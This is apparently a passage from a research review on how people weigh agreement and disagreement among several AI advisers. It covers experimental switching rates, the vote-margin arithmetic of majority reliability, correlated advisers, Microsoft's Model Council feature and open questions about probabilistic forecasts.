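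| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

Unanimous advice made people much more likely to switch answers, but they switched to wrong answers nearly as often as to right ones, and slightly more often on two tasks. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice. Some participants treated the vote as statistical evidence, while others felt pressure. One wrote that when the panel formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along".

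The preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) varied how an AI presented its advice, including whether the parts of the advice agreed. The advice was right in 75% of cases. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told right advice from wrong. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

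If people cannot tell an adviser's right answers from its wrong ones, and the adviser is right more often than they are, they do best by always following it. Following wrong advice is therefore not always over-trust. Over-trust causes harm when people could have checked the answer or put off the decision, but didn't because the answers were unanimous.

### How much trust a vote deserves

On a yes-or-no question where both answers start out equally likely, suppose that independent advisers are each right with probability p. If the majority has m more votes than the minority, the odds that it is right are

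(p/(1 − p))ᵐ.

Only the margin matters, so a vote of three to two is worth as much as a single adviser. The table compares these values, for advisers who are right 70% of the time, with how often Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched after disagreeing with the advice:

| Advice | Chance it is right, if independent | Switched on income | On reoffending | On dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
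| Five to none | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four to one | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three to two | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

On the reoffending and dating tasks, people followed a four-to-one majority about as often as a single adviser, although such a majority would be much stronger evidence if the advisers were independent. On every task, they followed a three-to-two majority less often than a single adviser. Some of this seemingly needless distrust may be justified. The advisers were all decision trees from one random forest, so they probably shared errors, and advisers tend to split on harder cases, where each is right less than 70% of the time.

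Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how much disagreement users should expect even from good advisers. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A user who took every such split as a warning would distrust a nearly perfect panel most of the time. A narrow vote does deserve less trust. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84% after an eight-to-six vote.

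Too little disagreement can also be a warning sign. Five independent advisers who each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly would be unanimous only 17% of the time. If a panel like this is unanimous much more often, its members may be making the same mistakes. Easy questions and differences in ability could also explain the agreement, so Sasahara and colleagues recommend adjusting for both before drawing that conclusion.

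Users may not make this adjustment. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. Someone who makes the same mistake with AI models would count a panel like Kohli's as nine independent votes, when it was worth about two. The experiments on second opinions and panels did not test this directly, because none of them both varied how closely related the advisers were and told participants.

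### Products that show several answers

In March 2026, Microsoft announced Model Council, a feature that compares models in Researcher, the Microsoft Copilot agent that writes research reports (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*). It is available through an early-access programme. GPT and Claude each research the same question and write a full report, and Researcher adds a summary of where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. Microsoft says users can then choose one report or combine the two "with higher confidence".

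Agreement between two models usually justifies some extra confidence, but Microsoft gives no figures on how much users gain or whether they make better decisions. The summary could help users reconcile several conflicting opinions, which Tsuchiya and Baba's participants found confusing. Keeping the full reports also lets users see why the models disagree. But users can still choose the report whose conclusions they like better, and if both reports rely on the same faulty source, the summary may list the resulting error as a point of agreement.

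### When people never learn the answer

These experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew. There is much less evidence about questions that nobody can answer yet. Tsuchiya and Baba found that their participants took agreement between AI agents as a sign of reliability. They describe an earlier study on social issues in which people did not, perhaps because many social issues have no correct answer for the agents to agree on. A forecast eventually turns out to be right or wrong, so people may treat forecasts more like the income task, but comparing these two studies can't show whether they do.

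These experiments did not cover how people respond to linked forecasts. Someone who gets a 35% chance of a recession by the end of 2028 and a 45% chance of one by the end of 2027 might average the two, keep the one that sounds more plausible or stop using the system. Someone who sees a forecast move from 35% in March to 30% in June might distrust the system for taking account of new data.

Researchers could study such reactions without waiting until 2028. They could show people forecasts on past questions, reveal how well the forecasts fit together or how many models agreed, and withhold the outcomes. If participants then stated the probability of each event, their Brier scores would show whether this information had helped. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues; Lu and colleagues; and Tsuchiya and Baba all recorded confidence on seven-point scales instead. A rise from 3.9 to 4.4 on such a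 scale shows that unanimous advice made people more confident, but not whether they became overconfident.
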